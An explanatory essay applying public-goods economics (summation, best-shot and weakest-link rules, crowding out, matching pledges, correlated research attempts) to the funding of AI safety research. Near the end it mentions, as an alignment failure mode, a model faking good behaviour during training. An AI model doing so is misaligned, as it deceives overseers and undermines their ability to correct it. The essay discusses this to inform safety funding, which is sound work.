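# Best-shot, summation and weakest-link public goods and the case for pooling AI safety research

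## Public goods and the three ways contributions combine

AI safety research aims to make AI models do what people intend and to detect when they do not. Much of it produces published findings that any developer in the world can use. Economists call such findings a public good. Everyone who benefits from a public good would rather somebody else paid for it, and the usual remedy is to share the cost.

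An AI safety method needs to be discovered only once, so if one laboratory or country can pay for the research everyone needs, it is unclear why fifty countries should share the bill. The answer depends on how separate efforts combine. They may add up, the largest may serve everyone, or the smallest may set the level for all, and the case for sharing the cost is different each time. Economists worked out the theory decades ago with dykes and missiles in mind.

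### Why published safety findings come close to a public good

A public good has two properties. One party can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* traces the first property to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. A grain of rice lacks the first property, because if Bob eats it, Sally cannot. A streetlight has both. If Bob pays for one, Sally can use its light to walk home too, and Bob cannot stop her.

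Published scientific ideas are also public goods. The encyclopedia separates an idea from its physical form. The idea of a steam engine is a public good, while any particular steam engine is a private good, because its owner can keep others from using it. The same distinction applies to safety research. Suppose a team publishes a way to tell from a model's internal workings that the model is concealing something. Other developers can use the method, and the team can still use it too. The processor time and researchers needed to discover it can't be shared in this way. An hour of processor time spent on one team's experiment is unavailable to every other team, and a researcher who takes a job in London is not at work in Beijing. So whoever hires the researchers and rents the processors bears the costs, while anyone who can read the paper benefits.

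A safety finding is a public good only if it is published. A finding that a company keeps in its own files can still be used without limit, but outsiders cannot get at it, so economists class it with cinemas and private clubs. There can be good reasons for secrecy. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some safety work also advances what models can do, and that some of it needs highly capable models. A government that worries about the military uses of AI may therefore hesitate to share a safety result with a rival. Publication also does not guarantee adoption, meaning a developer's actual use of a known safety method in its own models. Adoption takes that developer's own time and money.

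### Free riding

Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a radio station that costs 150 to set up. Bob and Sally each value the station at 100, so its combined value to them is 200, more than it costs. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays for everything, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains anything.

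Bob does better by keeping his money whether Sally pays (100 against 25) or not (0 against −50). Sally's reasoning is identical, so no station goes on air, although both would have preferred to share the cost. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of situations where sensible individual choices produce a bad result for everybody.

In this story, it doesn't matter whose money builds the station. A coin from Bob helps as much as a coin from Sally. For a long time, economists treated public goods in general this way, by adding up everyone's contributions.

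### Anarchia and the missile batteries

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a paper showing that contributions to a public good don't always add up as they would in a common pot. His main example was Anarchia, a low-lying island that will flood if the sea rises. Each citizen builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, but the sea comes in at the lowest point and floods the whole island. If one citizen builds three metres high and his neighbour builds only one, everyone gets one metre of protection and the extra two metres are wasted.

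His contrasting case was missile defence. Several batteries ring a city and fire at one incoming warhead. The city is destroyed unless at least one battery hits the warhead, and a single hit keeps everyone safe, however close the other shots came. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), in Econ Focus, the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives a similar example in which one successful interception of an asteroid protects the whole Earth. Cuts in greenhouse gases, by contrast, have to come from many countries, because one country's cuts do little if the others go on polluting.

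Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give research as their example of a best-shot good, like the missile battery, where the greatest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone. The question about the fifty countries is based on this model. The model may or may not fit AI safety research, whose stages differ considerably.

The rule that turns individual contributions into the total supply of a public good is its aggregation rule. Hirshleifer's own term was "social composition function", and Sandler (2006) treats that as another name for what later economists call the aggregation technology. Write xᵢ for the contribution of party i and X for the amount of the good that everyone ends up with. The three basic rules are then:

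- Summation: X = Σxᵢ, the sum of all contributions
- Best-shot: X = max xᵢ, the largest single contribution
- Weakest-link: X = min xᵢ, the smallest single contribution

Which rule applies to a public good depends on how the good can fail, so the same kind of object can follow different rules. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the defence of a city. The rule is summation if the wall's strength depends on the total labour put into it, weakest-link if the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, and best-shot if the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters. The word "wall" is therefore not enough to identify the rule, and the same caution applies to the word "safety".

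Even Anarchia is a less secure example than it looks. In Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the island is a square divided between a western and an eastern owner, each with a coastline two sides long. Brooks objects to the usual claim that the western owner has no reason to build if the eastern owner refuses. The western owner can put a dyke around *all* of his land, including the inland boundary, and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. This takes three sides' length of dyke instead of two. The neighbour can then use the inland dyke as well, and needs only two more lengths to be safe. They build five lengths in total, one more than they would need if they cooperated.

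This is a good objection, and it applies beyond this example. Cooperation is still worthwhile on Brooks's island, but it saves only one length of dyke in five, whereas in Hirshleifer's version it saves the island. The strict weakest-link rule holds only where a careful party cannot isolate itself from a careless one. It is not obvious whether a country could isolate itself from a dangerous AI model built elsewhere, and the answer matters a great deal for AI safety.

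### Cases between the extremes

Hirshleifer (1985), a three-page correction to the 1983 paper under the same title, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, redrew the diagram of the weakest-link case. The original diagram showed two islanders' preferences as curves where they should have been straight lines. As long as A's stretch of dyke is lower than B's, raising B's stretch does not benefit A, so A's wellbeing depends only on the height of his own stretch. Each islander therefore has some height beyond which he will not build, however high his neighbour builds. The correction did not change the original paper's conclusions or its three formulas.

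The correction is more useful for something it adds in passing. Hirshleifer noted that the faulty diagram would have been closer to right for cases in between summation and weakest-link, and he gave a formula for them. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each a weight, and add up:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

When supply is a weighted sum of contributions, giving every contribution a weight of 1 produces a summation good. Giving the smallest contribution a weight of 1 and the rest 0 produces a weakest-link good, and giving all the weight to the largest produces a best-shot good. Weights that fall as contributions get larger produce a case between weakest-link and summation. For example, contributions of 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give a supply of 2.75, compared with 1 under weakest-link and 6 under summation.

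Arce and Sandler think the intermediate cases, which they call weaker-link and better-shot, matter most, since the pure extremes are uncommon among real international problems. Under a weaker-link rule the smallest contribution counts most but not alone, and under a better-shot rule the same is true of the largest. Their numerical examples have two countries, each of which can contribute nothing, one unit or two. In one of their weaker-link examples, one unit from each country yields a benefit of 4 and two units from a single country yield 3, so spreading the effort is better. In the better-shot example, spreading yields 6 and concentrating yields 7, so concentrating is only slightly better. A second effort always has some value under this rule, which they illustrate with the polio vaccines. Jonas Salk's and Albert Sabin's vaccines were rivals, and the world gained from having the second-best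 as well as the best.

### Three funders

A small example makes it possible to run the three rules side by side. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real country or company. Three funders, A, B and C, can each spend money on a public good. A values it most, with v = 6; B has v = 3 and C has v = 1. Each funder's payoff is

v ln X − x

where X is the supply of the good, x is what that funder spends, and ln is the natural logarithm. Varian uses payoffs of the same general shape, a value times some function of the combined effort, minus the cost of one's own effort.

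The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Each doubling of X is worth the same to a given funder, about 4.2 to A, 2.1 to B and 0.7 to C, so going from 1 unit to 2 helps as much as going from 10 to 20. The payoff also falls without limit as X approaches zero, but this is an artifact of the logarithm and has no significance for the example. The example assumes that the three funders are equally good at research and that a funder's wealth doesn't affect what it will pay. The second assumption suits Varian's subject, the reliability of computer systems, better than it suits military alliances, where rich and poor members carry different shares of the burden.

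Suppose, to see how the formulas work, that A spends 3, B spends 2 and C spends 1.

| | Summation | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply X | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Payoff to A (spends 3) | 7.75 | 3.59 | −3.00 |
| Payoff to B (spends 2) | 3.38 | 1.30 | −2.00 |
| Payoff to C (spends 1) | 0.79 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

If A, B and C contribute 3, 2 and 1 units of money, they get six units of the good under summation, three under best-shot and one under weakest-link. Under best-shot, B's and C's contributions add nothing because A's is larger. Under weakest-link, A wastes the most, two of its three units. Funders left to themselves would not choose these amounts under any of the rules, and what they would choose depends on the rule.

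### One producer is not one payer

The formulas use xᵢ for both what party i pays and what party i produces, which assumes that every funder runs its own laboratory with only its own money. In practice these amounts differ. The producer carries out the research and the payers finance it, and one producer can have many payers.

Lighthouses are an old example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1848 that no one would build a lighthouse out of personal interest, since the builder cannot make passing ships pay for the light. Mill's solution was a compulsory levy by the state. A headland needs only one lighthouse, but that is no reason for one shipowner to bear the whole cost.

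The best-shot column of the table shows how much the distinction can matter. There, A, B and C run three separate laboratories, and the world benefits only from the largest effort, 3 units. If they put the same money into a single laboratory, the largest effort becomes 6 units and the payoffs rise to those in the summation column: 7.75, 3.38 and 0.79. All three are better off without spending more. This assumes that six units of money in one place buy six units of research, which a real laboratory might not manage. So one good laboratory may be enough to produce the research, and the fifty countries could still have reason to share its cost.

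Sharing does not eliminate free riding. If C keeps its one unit and lets A and B fund the laboratory, supply drops only from 6 to 5 and C's payoff rises from 0.79 to 1.61.

Under the weakest-link rule, the distinction is reversed. Anarchia needs a dyke on every citizen's land, so there must be many producers, but one rich citizen could pay for much of the construction. In the example, if A gives one of its three units to C, all three efforts become 2, and supply doubles from 1 to 2 while total spending stays at six units. A's payoff rises from −3.00 to 1.16, so even a purely self-interested funder would gain from making the gift.

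## When contributions to research add up

Under the summation rule, the funders share one total, and each of them decides only how much to add.

### Where each funder stops

A, B and C again have values v of 6, 3 and 1, and payoffs of v ln X − x. One more unit of spending costs a funder 1 and brings it a marginal benefit of v/X, the slope of v ln X. A funder therefore keeps adding money while v/X is above 1 and stops once the total X reaches its own v. A wants a total of 6, B wants 3 and C wants 1.

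They can't all get what they want, because there is only one total. Suppose B starts by giving 3. A still wants 6, so it adds 3. But at a total of 6, B's last unit brings B a benefit of only 3/6 for a cost of 1, so B cuts back. A replaces whatever B withdraws, until A gives 6 and B and C give nothing. No funder can then gain by changing its own spending alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

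At this point a further unit of research would be worth 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.17 to C, or about 1.67 altogether, and it would cost 1. Nobody buys it, because even A would only break even. The efficient total counts everyone's benefit:

6/X + 3/X + 1/X = 1, so X = 10

Under Samuelson's condition, the efficient amount of a public good is the amount at which everyone's marginal benefits add up to the cost of one more unit. For a private good such as rice, only the eater's own benefit counts. In the example, the three funders' combined payoff is 11.92 when their contributions total 6 and 13.03 when they total 10.

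### Large beneficiaries carry small ones

In this example, A gets 60% of the benefit and pays the whole cost. Economists call this pattern exploitation of the rich by the poor, and Buchholz and Sandler trace the hypothesis to a 1965 book by the economist Mancur Olson. "Exploitation" is too harsh a word, because B and C have done nothing to A. A finds six units worth buying whether or not anyone helps.

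In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser extended the argument to relations between countries. They concluded that an alliance will get too few resources and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share, and they supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations. Buchholz and Sandler respond to exceptions with two variants of the hypothesis, in which the burden falls on the member that wants the good most or on the one that can produce it most efficiently. A carries the burden because it wants the research most, and it need not be the richest of the three.

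The example exaggerates the imbalance. A real funder that had spent 6 would have less money left and would cut back somewhat. B and C, which got the research for free, would have money to spare and might pay for a little more. So in practice small beneficiaries usually pay something, but less than their share.

For a given sum of benefits, the total falls further short when the benefits are spread more evenly. With these payoffs, the funders supply an amount equal to the largest v, while the efficient amount is the sum of all of them. Fifty countries mildly concerned about AI safety, with a v of 1 each, would supply 1 unit of research when 50 would be efficient. If one country cared intensely and had a v of 30, and twenty others had a v of 1 each, the efficient amount would still be 50, but they would supply 30.

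### Neutrality and crowding out

Moving money between funders often changes nothing, even when A pays too much and B too little. Explaining why requires an example in which several funders contribute and their wealth matters.

Two hypothetical countries, D and E, have budgets of 10 and 8. Each country's payoff is the money it keeps for other purposes multiplied by the total amount of research. A contributor therefore gives until the amount it keeps equals the research total. D gives 4 and E gives 2, so the total is 6 and each keeps 6. If one unit moves from D's budget to E's, each country has 9, gives 3 and keeps 6, so the total is still 6.

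The economist Peter Warr established this result, known as neutrality, in 1983. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). They found that a small redistribution among contributors leaves the total unchanged, while a larger one changes who contributes and therefore the total.

Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, give a short proof. For any given total X, there is one amount c that a contributor with budget w wants to keep, so its gift is

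g = w − c(X)

If 1 unit of budget moves from one country to another, the country that gains it gives 1 more at the same total X, and the country that loses it gives 1 less. The gifts still add up to X, so X is still the equilibrium.

The same logic undermines government grants. Suppose an authority taxes D and E one unit each and spends the 2 units on research. D now gives 3 and E gives 1, so the total including the grant is still 6. Economists call this crowding out. Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020) review this literature in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* and credit Warr and Roberts with showing that in the standard model such a grant displaces private giving dollar for dollar.

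An outside foundation that brings new money does better, though not by much. If it gives 3 units and taxes nobody, D gives 3, E gives 1 and the total rises from 6 to 7. D and E together cut their own giving by 2 units, which offsets two thirds of the gift. If there were ten such contributors and all of them kept giving, the same 3 units would add only about 0.27 to the total.

The effect is stronger in the example of A, B and C. If a new international fund pays for 2 units, A cuts its own spending from 6 to 4 and the total stays at 6. If the fund pays for 8, A stops spending and the total rises to 8. The fund could then truthfully report that it paid for 8 units of research, although it raised the total by only 2.

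### Where neutrality fails

Neutrality holds exactly only under demanding conditions. One is that nobody loses more than they were giving. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) explains this condition with diagrams. If 3 units move from E, which was giving only 2, to D, then E has 5 left. That is less than the 6 it was keeping, so it gives nothing. D now has 13 and gives 6.5, so the total rises by half a unit.

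For fifty countries, the most important condition is that everyone involved already contributes. Faias and colleagues cite James Andreoni's result that in a large group only the richest member gives. Most countries would then be noncontributors, and transferring money from them to a contributor can raise the total. Faias and colleagues describe how Cornes and Sandler used this to make everyone better off. Suppose one country funds all the research and spends a tenth of any extra income on it. If 49 others each give it one unit of money, research rises by 4.9 units. Each of the 49 gets 4.9 units of research for 1 unit of money, which is worthwhile if it values a unit of research at more than about a fifth of a unit of money. A country that paid alone would get only a tenth of a unit of research, so the 49 have to act together.

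Neutrality also assumes that contributors care only about the total, not who supplied it. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, argued that this assumption has "untenable implications". Andreoni's alternative is "warm glow", a benefit that people get from their own giving. A government that wants credit for a national AI safety programme has a motive of this kind, so it will not cut the programme by a full dollar for every dollar that an international fund spends.

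Neutrality also requires that prices stay the same and that contributors know one another's incomes. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails if contributors consider how their own giving affects prices, even when all the countries are identical. When incomes are private information, according to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, a grant can displace contributions worth less than, the same as, or more than the grant itself.

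Governments violate several of these conditions at once, so partial crowding out is more likely in AI safety funding than exact neutrality. A fund's planners should expect each new dollar to add less than a dollar of research where someone already pays for similar work, and to add the most where no one does.

### Matching and conditional pledges

A fund can avoid much of this problem by lowering the price of an extra unit of research instead of simply handing over money. Suppose B pays 0.3 and C pays 0.1 of the cost of every unit that A buys. Each unit then costs A 0.6, so A keeps buying until 6/X = 0.6, which gives the efficient total of 10. A pays 6, B pays 3 and C pays 1, in proportion to what each gains.

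This looks fair, but B and C would refuse it. They were already getting six units for free, and the extra research is worth less to them than they would have to pay. Suppose instead that they help pay only for units beyond the six that A would have bought anyway. A still buys 10 units, and the four extra units cost A 2.4, B 1.2 and C 0.4.

| | No matching | Matching from the first unit | Matching beyond six units |
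|---|---|---|---|
| Total research | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| A pays (payoff) | 6 (4.75) | 6 (7.82) | 8.4 (5.42) |
| B pays (payoff) | 0 (5.38) | 3 (3.91) | 1.2 (5.71) |
| C pays (payoff) | 0 (1.79) | 1 (1.30) | 0.4 (1.90) |

Only the last column leaves all three better off than they were without an agreement. Its weakness is that somebody has to know the baseline, and A has an incentive to claim that it would have bought only three units on its own, so that the matching starts earlier.

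More general results support this. Faias and colleagues report a proof by Varian that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other, and one by Liu that small matching grants benefit everyone if everyone already contributes. Bergstrom and Andreoni (1996), in *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?*, found that a higher rate of subsidy always raises the supply if people want more of both public and private goods as they get richer. Neutrality doesn't prevent this, because a subsidy makes the next unit cheaper for the person deciding whether to buy it.

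Conditional pledges can reach the same total without a subsidy. Suppose A promises 8.4 units, B 1.2 and C 0.4, and each promise is void unless the other two pay. If B drops out, the deal collapses, A goes back to buying 6, and B's payoff falls from 5.71 to 5.38, so B stays. If the pledges were unconditional, B could leave and still benefit from the other 8.8 units, for a payoff of 6.52. A's threat to go back to 6 is credible because A would choose 6 if it were paying alone.

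Any condition that ties one contribution to another has to be explicit. Cornes and Sandler showed that public goods are better supplied when each contributor expects the others to give more in response to its own gift, but Robert Sugden objected that the only consistent expectation is that the others will give less. Without a rule that ties the contributions together, each contributor has good reason to expect that the others will use its gift as a chance to save their own money.

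### Safety work that plausibly adds up

Some kinds of AI safety work are close to summation goods, in which each contribution adds to the total. If two teams search different models for ways to make them behave dangerously, the world has both lists of failures. Test questions written in Nairobi add to those written in Toronto. A laboratory that repeats another's experiment adds evidence to the original result. None of this work requires the contributor to be the best in the world, so a country without a frontier developer could usefully do it.

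Even when contributions add up, the total depends on how teams divide the work. If a model has 100 possible weak points and three teams each have time to check 30, they will cover about 66 different ones if they choose independently at random. Dividing the list would let them cover 90 at the same cost. Some overlap is worth funding because a second team may catch what the first missed, but planned replication is much more valuable than accidental replication.

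### Spillovers and exploratory research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most specific argument that the world has too little of some kinds of safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in the article's recommendation of compulsory insurance. However, the argument that there is too little research does not depend on that recommendation.

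Trout starts from two features of research, its spillovers (benefits to people who did not pay for it) and its large upfront costs. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for other assets. A company that pays for a new safety method therefore bears the whole upfront cost, while its competitors share the benefit.

This doesn't apply equally to all safety work. Companies have a strong commercial reason to stop their models from making things up, because customers want reliable products. They have also worked hard to refine reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Trout expects the shortage in exploratory research, such as the search for ways to build AI systems that are safe by design, where progress may require breakthroughs. Companies also underinvest in research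 on rare catastrophes, because it gives them little reliable advantage in the market.

Upfront costs make free riding worse. In the earlier example, A, B and C still got 6 of the efficient 10 units. Suppose instead that a project costs 8, yields nothing until it is fully paid for, and is worth 6 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. Together they value it at 10, but none of them will start it alone, so it doesn't get done. The radio station had the same problem. Strictly speaking, this isn't summation, because the first seven units of money buy nothing.

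Trout's evidence for an actual shortage is indirect. It includes reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should be prioritized more or much more. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. That is reasonable, but a government can't measure the size of the gap from an opinion survey.

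Trout regards public grants as essential and suggests that an insurance mandate could also help. If AI companies had to insure each other through a jointly owned insurer, they would in effect be paying into a common safety laboratory. Trout concedes that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. The mandate would therefore leave out some of the exploratory work that the argument was about.

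### Diminishing returns and scarce researchers

Adding up research is also different from adding up money. Suppose each laboratory's output is the square root of its budget, so that doubling the output takes four times the money, and the laboratories' outputs add up. A now spends 1.8 on its own laboratory, B spends 0.45 and C spends 0.05. All three contribute because the first money a laboratory receives is very productive. Cornes and Hartley proved that giving nothing is never a funder's best choice under a family of rules that includes this one. There is still some free riding, though less than before, as A pays 78% of the cost and gets 60% of the benefit.

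When the three funders act separately, their laboratories produce 2.24 units of research for 2.3 units of money. The efficient plan spends 5 units, divided equally among the three laboratories, and produces 3.87. C's laboratory should get as much as A's even though C cares least about the results, and most of its money would have to come from A and B. If a common fund collected the same 5 units and gave them all to one laboratory, it would produce 2.24, the same amount the separate funders get for less than half the money. In this example the funders should pool their payments and keep three producers. If the work needs one very expensive machine, they should fund a single laboratory instead, because three laboratories that each received a third of the machine's price would produce nothing.

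More laboratories don't help if they all need the same people. If a new fund raises spending on safety research by 10% and the number of qualified researchers grows by only 4%, their pay goes up by nearly 6%. Existing funders then get less research for the same budget, so the new fund displaces some of their work even if none of them cut their spending. Higher pay will eventually attract more researchers, but training them takes years. A fund that expects this shortage could spend part of its money on training, so that there are more people to hire with later contributions.

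## When the single best effort serves everyone

If AI safety research follows the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so one rich country or company could do the research for everyone. But the rule doesn't determine which one would pay or whether it would pay enough.

### Who pays when only one project counts

A, B and C again have values v of 6, 3 and 1 and payoffs of v ln X − x, but X is now the largest of their three projects. A funder acting alone would spend its own v. If A spends 6, B and C would each have to spend more than 6 to improve on A's project, so they spend nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium with the same result as summation.

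In a second equilibrium, B spends 3 and A spends nothing. Under summation, A would add 3 units to B's 3, but under best-shot it would have to fund all 6 units itself to raise the level from 3 to 6. That would cost A 6 and bring it a benefit of only 6 ln 2, or 4.16. A does better to use B's research for free, which gives it a payoff of 6 ln 3, or 6.59, compared with 4.75 if it funded a project of 6 itself.

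With these payoffs, a funder will accept another funder's project if its size is at least v/e, about 37% of what the first funder would have built. A will therefore accept any project above 2.2 units. C's project of 1 unit is too small for either A or B, so C is never the sole provider.

A and B would each like the other to pay. A gains 1.84 if B pays, and B gains 5.08 if A pays. Whichever convinces the other that it will never pay gets the research for free, so A, the funder that cares most about safety, has a reason to appear to care less than it does. If B pays instead of A, the project is half the size and the three funders' combined payoff falls from 11.92 to 7.99.

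If the countries are identical, none is the obvious one to pay. Arce and Sandler call this the curse of symmetry, a phrase they take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It persists in their better-shot example, where a second effort has some value and each unit costs 2. If one country supplies two units and the other none, their payoffs are 3 and 7. If the other country adds one unit, its own payoff stays at 7 and the first country's rises to 5. Both outcomes are equilibria, and in both the countries still have to settle who supplies two units.

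### One project with several payers

The efficient project is 10 units, the same as under summation and more than any funder would choose. A won't pay for that alone, because its payoff would fall from 4.75 to 3.82. In the last two columns of the table below, A pays 6, B pays 3 and C pays 1, and the columns differ only in where the money goes.

| | A pays alone | B pays alone | Shared, one project | Shared, three equal projects |
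|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 6 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Supply X | 6 | 3 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Payoff to A | 4.75 | 6.59 | 7.82 | 1.22 |
| Payoff to B | 5.38 | 0.30 | 3.91 | 0.61 |
| Payoff to C | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Combined payoff | 11.92 | 7.99 | 13.03 | 2.04 |

One producer is enough here, but one payer is not, because sharing the cost buys a better project.

If they split the 10 units equally among three laboratories, each laboratory produces 3.33, so the world gets 3.33, barely more than B achieves alone with 3. An international fund whose members each insisted on a laboratory at home would get this result. Splitting is better for summation work with diminishing returns, where three laboratories produced far more than one. A fund therefore has to know which kind of work it is paying for before it decides how many laboratories to support.

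Once outsiders can fund the leading laboratory, contributions to it are summed, and free riding returns as in the summation case. If B's laboratory accepts outside money, A will add 3 units to B's 3, since that raises A's payoff from 6.59 to 7.75. But B then has a reason to spend less and let A replace the money.

Which agreement the funders will accept depends on what they expect to happen without one. If they expect A to pay for everything, B and C will reject payments of 6, 3 and 1, as they did under summation. If they expect B to pay alone, the same payments leave all three better off. So the funders could agree on the efficient project and still disagree about how to split the cost, because each would describe what happens without an agreement in the way that favors its own position.

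### Waiting for someone else to act

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simpler version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma, in 1985. Each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts pays a cost c. Suppose that they are all alike, can't coordinate, and each act with probability p. In equilibrium, each person must be indifferent between acting, which yields b − c, and leaving it to the others, which yields b unless all n − 1 of them also stay put. This requires that

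(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

If the cost of acting is half the benefit, each of two people acts half the time, and a quarter of the time nobody acts. With 50 people, each acts only 1.4% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 49%. So in theory a larger group is less likely to get the good, although any one member could provide it. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments tend to confirm that individuals in larger groups act less often, but they usually don't find that the group as a whole does worse.

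One possible reason is that some people like to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) argue in *Let Me, or Let George?* that large groups can avoid the problem if a significant minority want to act themselves, even when they believe that others would otherwise do it.

Governments can act next year instead of now, so the problem may show up as delay. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modelled it as a waiting game. Everyone values the good equally, but each person's cost of providing it is known only to that person. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost eventually provides the good. That person is the right provider, but everyone goes without the good in the meantime.

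The good can be provided without delay if everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain and the good is useful only for a limited time. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) proved this in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* by reasoning backwards from the end. Suppose a safety method costs 6 to develop and would be useful for ten years, and each year of use is worth 3 to country F and 1 to country G. Developing it is worthwhile for F until year 8 but for G only until year 4. After year 4, F knows that G will never act, so F acts immediately. Just before year 4, G expects this and waits for F, so F gains nothing by waiting then either. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so F develops the method at the start.

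In their model, other things being equal, the volunteer is the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient party, or the one that will benefit for longest. This holds even if the parties disagree about how to do the job, as long as each would rather have any other party do it than do it itself. Otherwise, a party may volunteer just to keep a rival from doing the job. A government that distrusts another country's safety research could start its own project for this reason, and the world might then have two projects when it needed only one.

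Governments rarely know each other's stakes this well. In *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023), each party knows only its own value for the good, and some parties are more likely than others to value it highly. Other things being equal, the party that the others believe cares more provides the good sooner, because the others expect it to give in and so wait longer. Li applies this to an attack on Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong in 2011. After the attack, China stood to gain more from regional security than its neighbours did, and within months it took the lead in organising joint patrols.

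Li also has a striking result about large groups in which everyone has the same cost c and discounts the future at the same rate r. Let V be the highest value that anyone in the group could have. A party with that value can act now and get V − c, or it can wait. If the others provide the good at a rate of h per year, waiting is worth V·h/(h + r). The two are equal when

h = r(V − c)/c

In a large group, the good arrives at about this rate, and everyone loses a fraction c/V of its value to delay. If the cost is 8, the highest possible value is 10 and the discount rate is 5%, the average wait is 80 years and everyone loses 80% of the value. If the highest possible value is 40 instead, the average wait is 5 years and the loss is 20%.

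The number of parties doesn't appear in the formula, so forty more mildly interested countries would not shorten the wait, while one country with a much larger possible stake would shorten it a great deal. Bliss and Nalebuff were more optimistic, finding that a large enough group gets the good without any loss, but Li shows that this requires someone for whom the cost is negligible compared with the benefit. That may be true of a cheap experiment but is unlikely for a research programme that needs thousands of processors.

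### Several attempts at an uncertain discovery

So far we have assumed that every project delivers what its funder paid for. In practice research often fails, and this is the best argument for paying for more than one attempt, even if the world needs only one success.

If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds 66% of the time. Each further attempt adds less, because it matters only if all the earlier ones fail. The first adds 30 percentage points, the second 21, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10.

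These diminishing returns determine how many attempts are worth paying for. Suppose that each attempt costs 1 and that a success is worth 6 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. A second attempt is worth 0.21 × 6 = 1.26 to A, which is more than it costs. A third would be worth only 0.88, so A stops at two, with a 51% chance of success. B and C pay for no further attempts. A success is worth 10 to all three together, so the third attempt is worth 1.47 to the group and the fourth 1.03. They should fund four attempts, which have a 76% chance of success. When success is uncertain, it is therefore worth having more producers, and also more payers, since A won't fund the extra attempts alone.

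The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, three attempts have the same 30% chance of success as one but cost the funders three times as much.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose three projects all assume that people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. Each project has a 60% chance of succeeding if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so each has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 47%, compared with 66% if the projects were independent, and adding more projects that rely on the same assumption could not raise it above 50%.

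A fund that already supports these three projects could add a fourth of the same kind, which would raise the chance of success by about 2 percentage points. Adding a project that does not rely on the shared assumption would raise the chance by almost 11 points, even though that project has only a 20% chance of working. A committee that ranked proposals one at a time would probably turn down the unusual project because it looks worse on its own.

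### How independent the attempts are

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked a similar question about seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI models behave as people intend. They compared the techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may not provide safety. They studied layered defence, where developers use several techniques at once and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The techniques play the same role as the batteries in the missile example. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide.

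Three of the cheapest techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version that replaces the human judges with an AI model, and training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor. They have almost the same weaknesses. All three can fail if a model starts faking good behaviour early in training, if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, or if good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations. They are cheap, and fail together, because they all fit into the way companies already build models.

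The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses put developers at a greater commercial disadvantage. One of them, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act in the world. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to use something else. They think private laboratories are unlikely to accept this disadvantage and that publicly financed programmes might be better placed to do so. They also found that combining debate with representation engineering would avoid most of the failure modes with less of a disadvantage, provided the two techniques are compatible. In debate, two AI models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

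Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they derived the overlaps by argument instead of measuring them. Layered defence also differs from a set of research projects, because two techniques can share a weakness in use even if the projects developing them face different obstacles. Still, if a shared assumption is false, every project that relies on it is at risk. The analysis at least gives funders a reason to ask what would make several of their projects fail at once, and to be wary of counting ten similar projects as ten separate attempts.

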